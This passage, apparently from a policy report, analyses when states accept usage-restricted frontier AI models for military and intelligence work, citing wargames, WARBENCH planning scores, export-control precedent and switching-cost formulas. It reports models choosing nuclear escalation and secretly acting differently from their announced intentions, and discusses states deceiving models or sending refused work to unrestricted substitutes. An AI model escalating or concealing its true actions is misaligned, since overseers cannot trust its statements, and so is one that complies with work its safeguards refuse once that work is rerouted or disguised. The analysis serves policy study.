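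Models also escalate when they play a crisis through to the end. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None of them chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

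These percentages come from only 14 appearances per model (a game against its own copy counts as two), and they depended heavily on the rules. GPT-5.2 reached tactical use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The countries were invented, and a model may accept in a game what it would refuse in a real operation. Still, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear.

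These results are weak evidence of how much help an aggressor would get. A government that has already decided to invade needs target lists, fuel schedules and orders, not a model that chooses war from a list. None of these tests measured whether a model would refuse to write those documents when told what they were for. The government can also ignore a recommendation against war, which is not a refusal to help.

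A state could also ask the model again. In the nuclear benchmark, five runs of the same escalation prompt all gave the same answer only 43% of the time. Answers also varied by country, and nuclear options made up 31% of the answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

A state that wanted more aggressive advice couldn't rely on getting it by switching to an open-weight model. The models at the two extremes of the nuclear benchmark, ERNIE and GLM, both have open weights, and the closed models fell between them. In the 2025 benchmark, Jensen and colleagues found that the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B were more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Llama 3.1 70B was about as escalatory as Claude.

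### Costs of depending on the supplier

A restrained supplier can expose a state to risks even if the model never refuses a request. The supplier may be able to see the state's work, change the model or withdraw it, and these risks affect everything the state does with the model.

When a developer hosts the model, it can read what its customer asks. A sudden run of questions about one country's ports could reveal an operation even if no single question did. A careful ministry would keep its most secret work off a hosted model, and would lose the model's help with that work just as if the model had refused. A copy on the state's own closed network, such as Claude Gov, avoids this problem.

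A host can also replace a model with a newer version that behaves differently. Staff then have to retest their procedures, and the new version may refuse work that the old one did. A state with a copy on a closed network can keep the old version, but it then goes without any improvements in the new one.

The expected loss from a developer withdrawing its model could exceed the loss from all the model's refusals. Suppose a state gets the same value from a hosted model every month, has a 5% chance each year of losing access, and would need six months to get a replacement working. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months of value a year, or 2.5% of the model's annual value. If refusals remove 0.1% of that value, the expected loss from withdrawal is 25 times as large. The real risk may be worse than this average suggests, because a developer is most likely to withdraw a model over an operation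 it objects to, which may be when the state needs the model most.

A state loses less in a break with its supplier if it has a copy of the model on a closed network. After a break with Anthropic, the Defense Department would still have a working model if it could keep its copy, though the model would slowly go out of date.

Some of these risks come with any outside supplier. Even a company with no usage limits can go bankrupt, or its home government can order it to stop serving a customer. Usage limits are further evidence that a supplier is willing to refuse its customers. But a developer that publishes its limits may be easier to plan around than one that has none today and adds some after a scandal. A state that moved to a rival vendor's hosted model would still face most of these risks, while running a model itself would remove them.

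### Narrow limits and case-by-case permission

Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Defense Department that its two exceptions were narrow and affected almost no missions. If so, the Department had little to gain from switching to a weaker model. Officials replied that seeking a company's permission case by case would be unworkable.

Both sides could be right, because a narrow limit can still create doubt about a wider range of work. Suppose a limit rules out 0.1% of an agency's work, but another 3% is close enough to the limit that someone has to ask first whether it is allowed. If the delay destroys half the value of that 3%, the agency loses the equivalent of 1.5% of its work, which is 15 times the refused share. During a fast-moving operation, the delay may destroy all of the value.

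The officials' objection applies more strongly to trained refusals and filters than to a contract. A refusal can stop work without warning. A contract term doesn't block anything by itself, so on a closed network the Department's own lawyers could decide whether a use was allowed. The parties could also agree on clearer definitions, or let the Department act on a reasonable reading of the contract and settle disagreements afterwards. That would remove most of the delay but weaken the limit.

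The developer's argument also has a gap, because missions that a limit has not affected so far are weak evidence about the next war, in which an army may want to let machines make more decisions. Records of how often units stopped to ask for permission, and how long they waited, would show whether the delays have been a real problem or are mainly a worry about the future.

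## When a weaker model is good enough

A state that switches to a substitute model loses some capability, but it may not need what it loses. A model is adequate if it performs a stated task to the standard the state needs, even if better models exist.

Suppose an intelligence agency translates 10,000 intercepted messages a day and can tolerate errors in 5% of them. A frontier model gets 1% wrong and an open-weight model gets 4% wrong. The open-weight model makes four times as many errors, so it is far from parity, but it is still adequate, meaning that the agency can do the work without the frontier model. The agency may still be willing to give something up to avoid 300 extra errors a day.

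A model can be adequate for one task and useless for a closely related one. For example, a model that finds flaws in software may be unable to break into a network on its own. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of when developers should release weights, therefore defines an adequate substitute for a particular capability and time horizon. It also separates getting the weights from using them effectively, since a state that downloads a model today may need time before its staff can depend on it.

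### The foreign-availability test

A similar question has arisen in American export-control law for decades. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted sales of militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc. Such a restriction costs exporters money and achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. According to *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, Congress responded in 1977 by telling the president to stop controlling goods that the Soviet bloc could freely get from other countries, unless national security required the control.

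Officials call this test foreign availability. Under section 5(f) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the government had to drop a licence requirement if a controlled country could get the goods from outside the United States "in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality", so that the requirement would be ineffective. The president could overrule the finding, but he then had to negotiate with the foreign suppliers' governments to cut off the supply. If that failed, the control lapsed after 18 months at most.

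The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* defines a foreign product as comparable in quality if it meets the specification on the control list and resembles the American product in key characteristics, such as function, performance and service life. For a controlled country, it defines a sufficient quantity as the amount that meets the country's military needs.

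In 2014 an industry association claimed that China already made plasma etching machines for chip factories that were as good as the ones American companies needed a licence to sell there. Officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory that used a Chinese-made machine, and concluded that the export control was ineffective (notice in the Federal Register, 2015). In May 2015 a rule made the equipment eligible for an exception to the licence requirement (Federal Register, 2015).

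Personal computers followed the same pattern in 1989. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Commerce Department would recommend allowing sales of some mid-range machines to the Soviet bloc. According to Tech Insider's *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold*, the department had found that Taiwan, India, China and Brazil were freely exporting equivalents. The machines used a seven-year-old Intel processor.

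The test was slow in practice. By July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments and finished nine, which took 16 months on average. Two led it to lift a control, and in four it found no foreign availability. In the other three it decided that the existing rules didn't require a licence anyway. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* later called the procedure "seriously flawed". At the recent pace of AI, the frontier would gain about 19 points on Epoch's index in 16 months, more than twice the average gap between open and closed models. An assessment of AI models that took that long would therefore be out of date when it appeared.

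Commerce officials told GAO that the Defense Department often disputed findings that a substitute existed but had never opposed a finding that there was no substitute. The department evidently judged substitutes more harshly when accepting them would loosen controls on an enemy. It had the opposite incentive in February 2026, when it told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors.

A state can run as many copies of an open-weight model as its chips allow, so quantity would seldom be in doubt. Quality would be harder to judge. CAISI's scores put GLM-5.2 level with Mythos Preview on science questions but far behind it on writing attacks, so an official would have to find that a comparable model was available for the first use but not the second. The legal test is also closer to requiring an equal model than an adequate one. A state might be satisfied with a model that fails the test,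 so the lack of a comparable model doesn't prove that restraint on the frontier model limits anyone.

When officials lift export controls on a product because it is available abroad, they must also lift them on similar products that are no more advanced. Similar reasoning applies to AI models. Once a state can run an open-weight model that matches a closed model from six months earlier, and can remove the open model's refusals, restraints on the older closed model no longer limit the state.

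Governments have also kept controls that fail the test. In a 1996 order printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, President Clinton exempted encryption products from the test because he judged that exporting them could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. A developer may likewise keep a limit that others can get around, because it still causes some delay or because the developer doesn't want to take part. Congress repealed the 1979 test in 2018, according to the U.S. Code's *Export Administration*, though the Bureau's rules were still in the federal regulations in June 2026.

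### Fixed and contested tasks

How long a model stays adequate depends on whether the task's standard rises. For translating intercepts, sorting reports and recognising vehicles in photographs, it mostly doesn't. A model that can sort an army's reports well enough in 2026 will be able to sort similar reports in 2030, however much frontier models have improved by then. A developer can't remove this ability by restraining its later models.

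In a contested task, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software or countering its plans, how capable a model needs to be depends on the opponent's capability. Suppose an agency's AI model gets past a rival's defences in 90% of attempts. Under CAISI's statistical model, if the defences become 200 points harder on its scale and the agency keeps the same AI model, the success rate falls to 74%. Another 200 points lowers it to 47%.

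The agency can avoid this decline by updating its model as fast as the rival improves. A steady six-month lag may therefore be tolerable even in a contested task, but a state that relies on a copy it downloaded years ago will fall further behind. Commey assumes that an actor who obtains an adequate substitute will always have one. That holds for fixed tasks, but in a contested task the state has to keep obtaining new substitutes.

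How capable a model a state needs depends on the opponent it faces. A government planning to invade a small neighbour has to plan better than the neighbour's general staff, and a model well behind the frontier may be enough for that. If an ally with frontier models helps the neighbour, the government needs a much more capable model. Restraints on frontier models therefore hinder an aggressor most when its victim, or the victim's allies, can use those models in defence.

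A model that is good enough to find software flaws can quickly stop being good enough. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) collects figures from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs for a single version of the browser, 180 of them of high severity. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. A weaker model probably finds mainly the easier flaws, which a stronger model is likely to have found already, so each round of fixes leaves fewer flaws for an attacker with the weaker model to find.

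However, defenders benefit only once they have installed the fixes. Pesoli and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from finding flaws to checking reports and writing and releasing fixes, because the people doing this work can't keep up with the number of reports. The difficulty of breaking into an organisation that runs old, unpatched software changes little.

A fixed task can also become harder when people try to evade the model. An army that knows its opponent is using AI to find its tanks can disguise them or put out decoys, and people who suspect that someone is reading their messages can change their code words. A model that was adequate in peacetime may then fail in war.

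### Target lists, drones and networks

Armies compiled target lists with machine learning before they had frontier language models. The US military started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one unit recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. A system that is wrong four times in ten can still be useful if it searches images that nobody would have time to look at and people check what it finds.

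The check matters even more when the targets are people. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants and described its tools as aids for analysts.

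If the officers' account is right, Lavender met the army's standard but would have fallen far short of a stricter one. The choice of standard affected what the army could do more than the model's quality did. A frontier developer that refused to help compile such a list would have denied the army better accuracy, but the army could still have compiled the list.

Guiding a drone to a known place is an old, fixed task. In the 1991 Gulf War, American cruise missiles navigated partly by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Jamming and moving targets make guidance harder, but the outcome depends mainly on sensors, radio links and small specialised programs. Language models are too slow for split-second control. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models on a gaming laptop, and they took between 27 and 31 seconds to reach a decision. Restraint on frontier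 models therefore has little effect on a drone in flight. It may have more effect on the engineers who write the drone's software, but they no longer need the model once they have written it.

Attackers can often break into a network without a new software flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite two industry reports from 2025. In one, software flaws accounted for 20% of intrusions and stolen credentials for 22%; in the other, the figures were 33% and 16%. They argue that attackers choose whichever path is cheapest. These figures cover ordinary breaches, many of them by criminals, and a well-guarded ministry or power grid is a harder target. But a state can also buy flaws that its model can't find. In 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for previously unknown flaws in the iPhone.

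A weaker model is not good enough when it has to run the whole operation. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 usually stalled long before the strongest American models did. A state with experienced hackers could have them take over where the model gets stuck, so GLM-5.2 may be adequate as their assistant. A state without such hackers would gain much more from a frontier model, so that model's refusals would also hinder it much more.

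### Planning a campaign

Some planning tasks, such as calculating fuel needs or drawing up a convoy schedule, can be judged by a fixed standard that doesn't depend on the enemy, while others, such as deciding where to attack, depend on what the enemy will do. Some planning tools already use older models. COA-GPT, a US Army research system that drafts possible courses of action, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model.

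WARBENCH is the most direct comparison of open and closed models on such decisions. Li, Wang and colleagues wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, hid the names of the countries, and had nine models draft plans in early 2026. One scenario, based on a 2008 battle in Chad's capital, puts the model in command of the government's forces.

The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and covers the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of the army's own troops. Compliance is the share of times the model followed the law of war when a rule applied. The overall quality scores in the table are averages of the published scores for each terrain type.

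| Model | Weights | Quality, all | Quality, wars between states | Quality, forces over 3:1 | Compliance (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 92.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 88.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 85.0 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 79.0 | 2.9 |
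| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 75.6 | 5.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Open, small | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 35.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Open, small | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 38.5 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open, small | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Every closed model beat every open one, but the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, came close in scenarios about wars between states, scoring 0.84 to Gemini's 0.86. There were only 19 such scenarios, so the ranking could easily change. The gap was wider in scenarios where one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one.

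Refusals could reduce the closed models' lead. If the quality scores exclude refused scenarios, and a refusal is worth nothing to the state, GPT-5.4 Pro's score falls to 0.65 and DeepSeek-V3.2's to 0.68, while Claude Opus 4.6 stays ahead at 0.77. The closed models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union.

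The quality of the army's information mattered more than which large model it used. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical information with contradictory reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48, well below Llama 4 Maverick's score with accurate reports. An army with a weaker model and good information could therefore plan better than one with a frontier model and poor information. An enemy planting false reports can also damage a plan more than a developer withholding its best model.

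Small models are attractive at the front because they run without a connection to a data centre. Compression, which stores each weight in fewer bits, makes them smaller still. When Li and colleagues compressed the three small models from 16 bits to 4, the models lost between a fifth and almost half of their quality, and their legal compliance fell by more than 60%. Even compressed, they took 17 to 20 seconds on average to decide. The models planned poorly even before compression, so these results don't show how much a large open-weight model would lose.

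WARBENCH can't establish that any model is adequate for a real campaign, because nobody knows how a score of 0.71 translates into battles won. Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek graded the plans against checklists written by legal experts. All three were also among the nine models tested, and their scores could be too high if they favoured their own plans. In a trial on 27 scenarios, their legal judgements matched those of human experts in 85% to 93% of cases, which supports their grading of legal compliance more than their grading of tactics.

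The results also reflect only one point in time. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by about six months. If that holds for military planning, open-weight models released in the summer of 2026 plan roughly as well as the closed models in the table. A state that would have found Claude Opus 4.6 good enough in February could now get similar help without Anthropic's terms, though its opponents may also have better models by now.

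### Whether an aggressor would mind legal violations

The small models broke the law of war in 61.5% to 69% of the cases where a rule applied. A law-abiding army would consider them inadequate for that reason alone. Across all nine models, 38% of the violations involved disproportionate force and 27% were attacks on protected sites.

A government that has decided to start an unlawful war may not follow the rules on how to fight, though it can have practical reasons to follow them. Its officers may fear prosecution, its soldiers may be taken prisoner, and bombing hospitals wastes munitions and can bring other countries into the war.

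The small models would be of little use even to a government that didn't care about the law, because they also plan badly. Li and colleagues found that most violations occurred because the model failed to notice that a rule applied. A model that overlooks a hospital in a battlefield description is likely to overlook details that matter to the plan too, such as a bridge.

Whether an army cares about the law matters more with the large open-weight models, which broke the rules on 18% to 24% of occasions, against 8% to 15% for the closed models. A law-abiding army that switches to an open-weight model gets worse plans and must either accept more violations or pay lawyers to catch them. An army that ignores the law loses only planning quality, and it may even see the closed models' compliance with the law as a defect. The same open-weight model can therefore be good enough for an aggressor but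 not for the country defending itself. Frontier developers' limits on aggression would then be least effective against the governments they are meant to stop.

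## How large the gap must be before a state accepts restraint

A state that adopts a restrained model can do some of its work better but cannot do the tasks the model refuses. Whether the state is better off depends on how much more capable the model is than less restrained alternatives and on what share of the state's work it refuses.

Suppose the state has to pick one model for everything. The restrained model refuses a share a of the work and succeeds on a share F of the tasks it attempts. The substitute attempts everything and succeeds on a share U. If every task is worth the same, the restrained model completes (1 − a)F of the work and the substitute completes U. The state therefore prefers the restrained model when

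(1 − a)F > U,

so it tolerates refusals up to

a = 1 − U/F.

If the restrained model succeeds on 80% of tasks and the substitute on 60%, the state will accept losing up to a quarter of its work to the model's restraint. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so the limit is the same for success rates of 40% and 30%.

### The formula applied to real models

The table applies the formula to CAISI's benchmark scores, with Mythos Preview as the restrained model. The substitute is the open-weight GLM-5.2 in the first column of results and GPT-5.5, a rival frontier model, in the second, assuming that OpenAI has agreed to any use the state wants. "None" means that GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview, so the state would not accept any refusals.

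| Benchmark | Refusals tolerated if GLM-5.2 is the substitute (%) | Refusals tolerated if GPT-5.5 is the substitute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 1.6 | None |
| FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | 10 | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 16 | 10 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 40 | None |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 48 | 3 |
| ExploitBench (building browser attacks) | 63 | 29 |

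A state that mainly wanted science questions answered would switch from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.2 at a refusal rate of 2%, while a state that wanted browser exploits would stay even if the model refused more than half of its requests. If GPT-5.5 were available on looser terms, states would tolerate almost no refusals except on exploits. A developer's bargaining position therefore depends more on its lead over its closest rival than on its lead over open-weight models, as long as the rival accepts the state's terms.

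The figures are imprecise. If the two PortBench scores are off by one standard error in opposite directions, the tolerated share could be anywhere from 40% to 55%. On GPQA Diamond, it could be zero. Benchmark scores are also only a proxy for military value. No benchmark in the table measures how well a model plans a campaign, and ExploitBench gives credit for partial steps that may be worthless to an attacker who needs a finished exploit.

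The assumption that the substitute attempts everything is only partly true of GLM-5.2. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, but none of ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit with no stated malicious purpose. If the substitute refuses a share b of the work, the state tolerates a restrained model that refuses a share of up to 1 − (1 − b)U/F. On the PortBench scores, a substitute that refused 20% of the work would raise the tolerated share from 48% to 58%.

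### The gap in points

The formula can also be turned round to show how far ahead a model with a given refused share has to be. At the switching point the substitute succeeds on U = (1 − a)F of the tasks. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, the gap is then

G = 400 × log₁₀ [ (1 − (1 − a)F) / ((1 − a)(1 − F)) ].

The table gives this gap for several success rates and refused shares.

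| Success rate of the restrained model | 5% refused | 25% refused | 50% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 61 | 141 |
| 50% | 17 | 89 | 191 |
| 80% | 41 | 170 | 311 |
| 95% | 125 | 354 | 529 |

A model with an 80% success rate needs a 41-point lead to make up for refusing 5% of the work, and a 311-point lead to make up for refusing half. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scores 80% and has a lead over GLM-5.2 equivalent to about 300 points, almost enough to make up for refusing half the work.

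A restrained model needs a larger lead on easier work before a state will accept its restraint. When the restrained model succeeds on 95% of tasks, a substitute 125 points behind still succeeds on 90%, so the state gains little by putting up with refusals. On tasks that even the restrained model usually fails, a small lead in points makes a large proportional difference to the success rate.

The gap needed before a state accepts restraint can't be expressed as a fixed number of months. On CAISI's overall scale, about four months of frontier progress separate GLM-5.2 from Mythos Preview. That lead justifies losing almost half of the work to restraint on tasks like those in PortBench, but hardly any on tasks like those in GPQA Diamond.

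### A state that can use both models

So far the state has had to pick one model. If it can use both, it gives the restrained model everything that model will do and sends the rest to the substitute. It then completes

(1 − a)F + aU

of its work. This is more than the substitute achieves alone whenever F is larger than U, whatever the refused share. It is also more than the restrained model achieves alone whenever the substitute can do any of the refused work. The state faces no trade-off, however large or small the gap.

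Based on the PortBench scores, a version of Mythos Preview that refuses 10% of the work would complete 72% of it alone, and GLM-5.2 alone would complete 42%. Together they would complete 76%, compared with 80% if Mythos Preview refused nothing. Adding GLM-5.2 would therefore recover about half of the work lost to refusals.

A state can therefore agree to a developer's terms and use the restrained model, but still use something else for the work those terms forbid. Asking how large the gap must be before a state accepts restraint makes sense only if something prevents that substitution.

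Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave a civilian example in July 2026, after an AI agent system broke into its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the attack logs to frontier models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company now advises others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own servers before an attack. Commey notes that nobody has compared the two kinds of model on this task, so it is unknown how much quality Hugging Face lost by using the weaker one.

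### When a state cannot avoid the trade-off

The gap matters if the state can use only one supplier, a condition the U.S. government imposed on itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that President Trump and Secretary Hegseth ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They also barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, and MeriTalk reported that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

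The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) made a similar rule general. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. The memorandum also calls for the most advanced models from several vendors, so its aim is to have many suppliers, none of which can stop the government's work.

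A state that excludes the restrained model loses (1 − a)(F − U), the performance it gives up on work the model would have done. If Anthropic's two limits ruled out almost nothing and GPT-5.5 replaced Mythos Preview, the loss would be about 2 percentage points on PortBench and 16 on ExploitBench. A government might accept that loss to discourage other suppliers from setting limits. If its only substitute were GLM-5.2, the losses would be 38 and 36 points.

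A developer could also demand exclusivity by refusing to serve any state that keeps an unrestrained model for work the developer forbids. That would let the developer use its lead as leverage, but it would have to find out what other models the state was running. On a closed network, the developer usually can't see even how the state uses the model it supplied.

The gap also matters when the refused task is contested, because the target may have a frontier model's help while the attacker has only the substitute. If a frontier model would get through the target's defences half the time, a substitute 300 points behind would get through 15% of the time.

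Finally, the substitute may be inadequate for the refused task. The state still gains by using the restrained model for everything else, but it has to go without the refused work, deceive the model, pressure the developer or wait. In this case a wider gap leaves the state with fewer ways around the restraint without making the state more willing to accept it.

### What moves the switching point

If a state does have to choose, its decision depends on several things besides the gap and the refused share. The table starts with a restrained model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and refuses 25% of the work, then changes one assumption at a time. The sizes are invented. A higher switching point means the restrained model needs a larger lead to keep the state as a customer.

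| Change | Assumed size | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 170 |
| Task values | The refused quarter of the tasks carries half of the total value | 311 |
| Switching cost | Three months without a working model, spread over three years | 130 |
| Fear of withdrawal, mild | Expected loss of 2.5% of the restrained model's value | 181 |
| Fear of withdrawal, strong | Expected loss of 20% | 255 |
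| Urgency | Three months without a working model, spread over one year | 0 |
| Restraint adds legitimacy | Worth 4 percentage points of success | 141 |
| Restraint costs legitimacy | Worth minus 4 percentage points | 199 |

The switching point is higher when the refused requests are valuable. An agency with 1% of its requests refused, representing 34% of the total value, would stay with Mythos Preview if its work resembled PortBench but leave if it resembled SWE-Bench Verified.

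How much refusal a state will tolerate also depends on how well the restrained model would do the refused work. Suppose a state gets half of a model's value from exploit work and half from science questions, and the models perform as they do on ExploitBench and GPQA Diamond. With GLM-5.2 as the substitute, the state would tolerate losing 65% of the exploit work but only 40% of the science questions, because Mythos Preview would have failed at much of the exploit work anyway. If the developer refused all exploit work, where Mythos Preview's lead is largest, the state would switch to GLM-5.2, because Mythos Preview leads by only 1.5 percentage points on science questions.

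**Switching cost.** Because changing models takes time and money, the switching point is lower for a state that already uses the restrained model and higher for one that would have to give up a substitute it has already installed. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, describes what switching involves at the Defense Department. The head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven Smart Systems, its targeting and intelligence platform. Some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel, and others delayed the change because they expected the dispute to end.

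If the state in the table had no model during a 15-month approval, it would not switch even to an equally good model that refused nothing, at least when planning over three years. In practice, an agency can keep using the old model while the new one awaits approval, so it loses less by switching. That loss can also shrink quickly. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, also based on Reuters reporting, says that newer suppliers were getting onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, a process that had previously taken 18 months or longer. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had nearly finished leaving Anthropic.

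Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States depends on AI it can't replicate and "cannot easily walk away from". That is probably right about frontier AI as a whole, but the months after March 2026 suggest that leaving a single supplier is easier, at least when other suppliers are close behind and the government wants to move quickly.

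A state that expects to lose access to the restrained model values it less, so the gap must be larger before the state accepts restraint. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade, materially change or prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic, the majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

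The district court had found that Anthropic could not shut down the copies on the government's network, but a state acts on the risk it believes it faces, even if the evidence for that risk is weak.

In the clearest withdrawal so far, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic on June 12, 2026 from giving any foreign national, including its own noncitizen employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no way to comply except by disabling both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30. According to Tom's Hardware, France cited the episode when it announced it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier.

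An order like this could just as easily cut off an American model that had no usage limits. Fear of losing access therefore pushes states toward models they hold themselves, regardless of what those models refuse to do.

**Urgency.** The months lost in switching matter more to a state in a hurry. If it plans only one year ahead and switching would leave it without a model for three months, the switching point in the table falls to zero, so the state keeps the restrained model even if an equally good one without limits is available. Reuters' sources said the military kept using Claude during the conflict with Iran after the Defense Department had excluded Anthropic.

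Urgency has the opposite effect if the substitute is already installed, making a state more likely to switch. An officer who needs a plan within the hour can't wait for a developer to grant an exception, and a worse plan from a model that answers may be better than none. Hugging Face's advice to prepare a fallback in advance therefore matters for states as well, because a ministry that tests a substitute in peacetime has already done the work of switching when a crisis begins.

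**Legitimacy.** Using a model with published limits may reassure a state's allies, courts and citizens that it is not doing certain things. That benefit reduces the gap needed for the state to accept restraint. Dropping the limits can bring criticism, as the June memorandum did. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties.

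A government may also regard a private company's veto as illegitimate in itself. The memorandum bases public trust in the armed forces on an unbroken chain of command from elected leaders to soldiers, which leaves no place for a supplier. On that view, restraint has a political drawback, so the gap must be larger before the government accepts it. A government planning aggression probably gains little from limits that only its critics would value, though it might keep a restrained model for show while doing the forbidden work elsewhere.

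### Waiting for an adequate substitute

A state can stop accepting a restrained model even if the model's lead over the substitute never narrows. Suppose the lead stays at 200 points while both models improve at a fixed task. When the restrained model succeeds half the time, the state will tolerate refusals on up to 52% of its work. That limit falls to 18% when the model succeeds 90% of the time, and to 2% at 99%. By then the substitute succeeds almost as often, so the state gains little by accepting the refusals.

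A state that has no adequate substitute today therefore has a reason to wait for one. How long it waits depends on how many ways it has to get one. Commey's study includes a simple model of this. The routes it covers include independent development, theft, distillation and foreign releases. Each route j has a yearly rate λ_j, and in any short period of length Δt it delivers an adequate substitute with probability of about λ_j Δt. If the routes are independent, their rates add. The state gets its substitute as soon as the first route succeeds, so its expected wait in years is

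1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …).

Suppose the annual rates are 0.3 for a domestic programme, 0.4 for distillation and 0.5 for an open-weight release. Alone, these routes would take 40, 30 and 24 months on average. Together they have a rate of 1.2 and an expected wait of 10 months. If frontier developers stop distillation completely, the rate falls to 0.8 and the expected wait rises to 15 months. The state's chance of having a substitute within a year falls from 70% to 55%.

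Closing one route delays a state less when another route is fast. AISI found open-weight models up to seven months behind on long cyber tasks. If that lag were the average wait for an open-weight substitute, that route's rate would be about 1.7 a year. With the other two rates unchanged, the expected wait would be 5 months, and stopping distillation would add only one month. Using Epoch AI's average lag of four months instead would raise the open-weight rate to 3 a year.

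Commey warns against treating a published lag as a waiting time, because a model that matches the frontier of some months ago may still not be good enough for the state's task. Obtaining hardware can add to the wait, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together for Kimi K3. Commey's illustrative baseline rates of 0.95 a year for well-resourced adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders give average waits of about 13 and 17 months, but nobody has measured the real rates.

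States can also speed up some routes by putting more effort into them. In Commey's model, an actor that puts effort e into getting a substitute raises its rate to λ̄ + ke, where λ̄ is the rate without any effort and k is how much each unit of effort helps. The actor makes more effort when it values the capability more, so a state has the strongest reason to hurry when a restraint affects the work it cares about most. Effort is worth less when λ̄ is already high, so a state that expects an open-weight release soon has less reason to build its own model. Closing one of a state's routes gives it more reason to work on the others, and the 15 months in the example may then be too long.

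The model's other assumptions fail in ways that matter here:

- A constant rate means that a state which has already waited a year is no closer to success than when it began. That may be roughly true of waiting for someone else's release. A domestic programme has almost no chance of success in its first month and a much better one after years of work.
- The routes are not really independent. If open-weight developers train partly on the outputs of closed models, stopping distillation slows the open-weight route too, and the delay in the example would be longer than five months. A chip shortage could slow all three routes at once, while a leaked training method could speed them all up.
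- A single route can have several steps. A state that distils a model has to collect the outputs before it can train on them, so the times add. If it needs weights, chips and trained staff together, it waits for whichever comes last.
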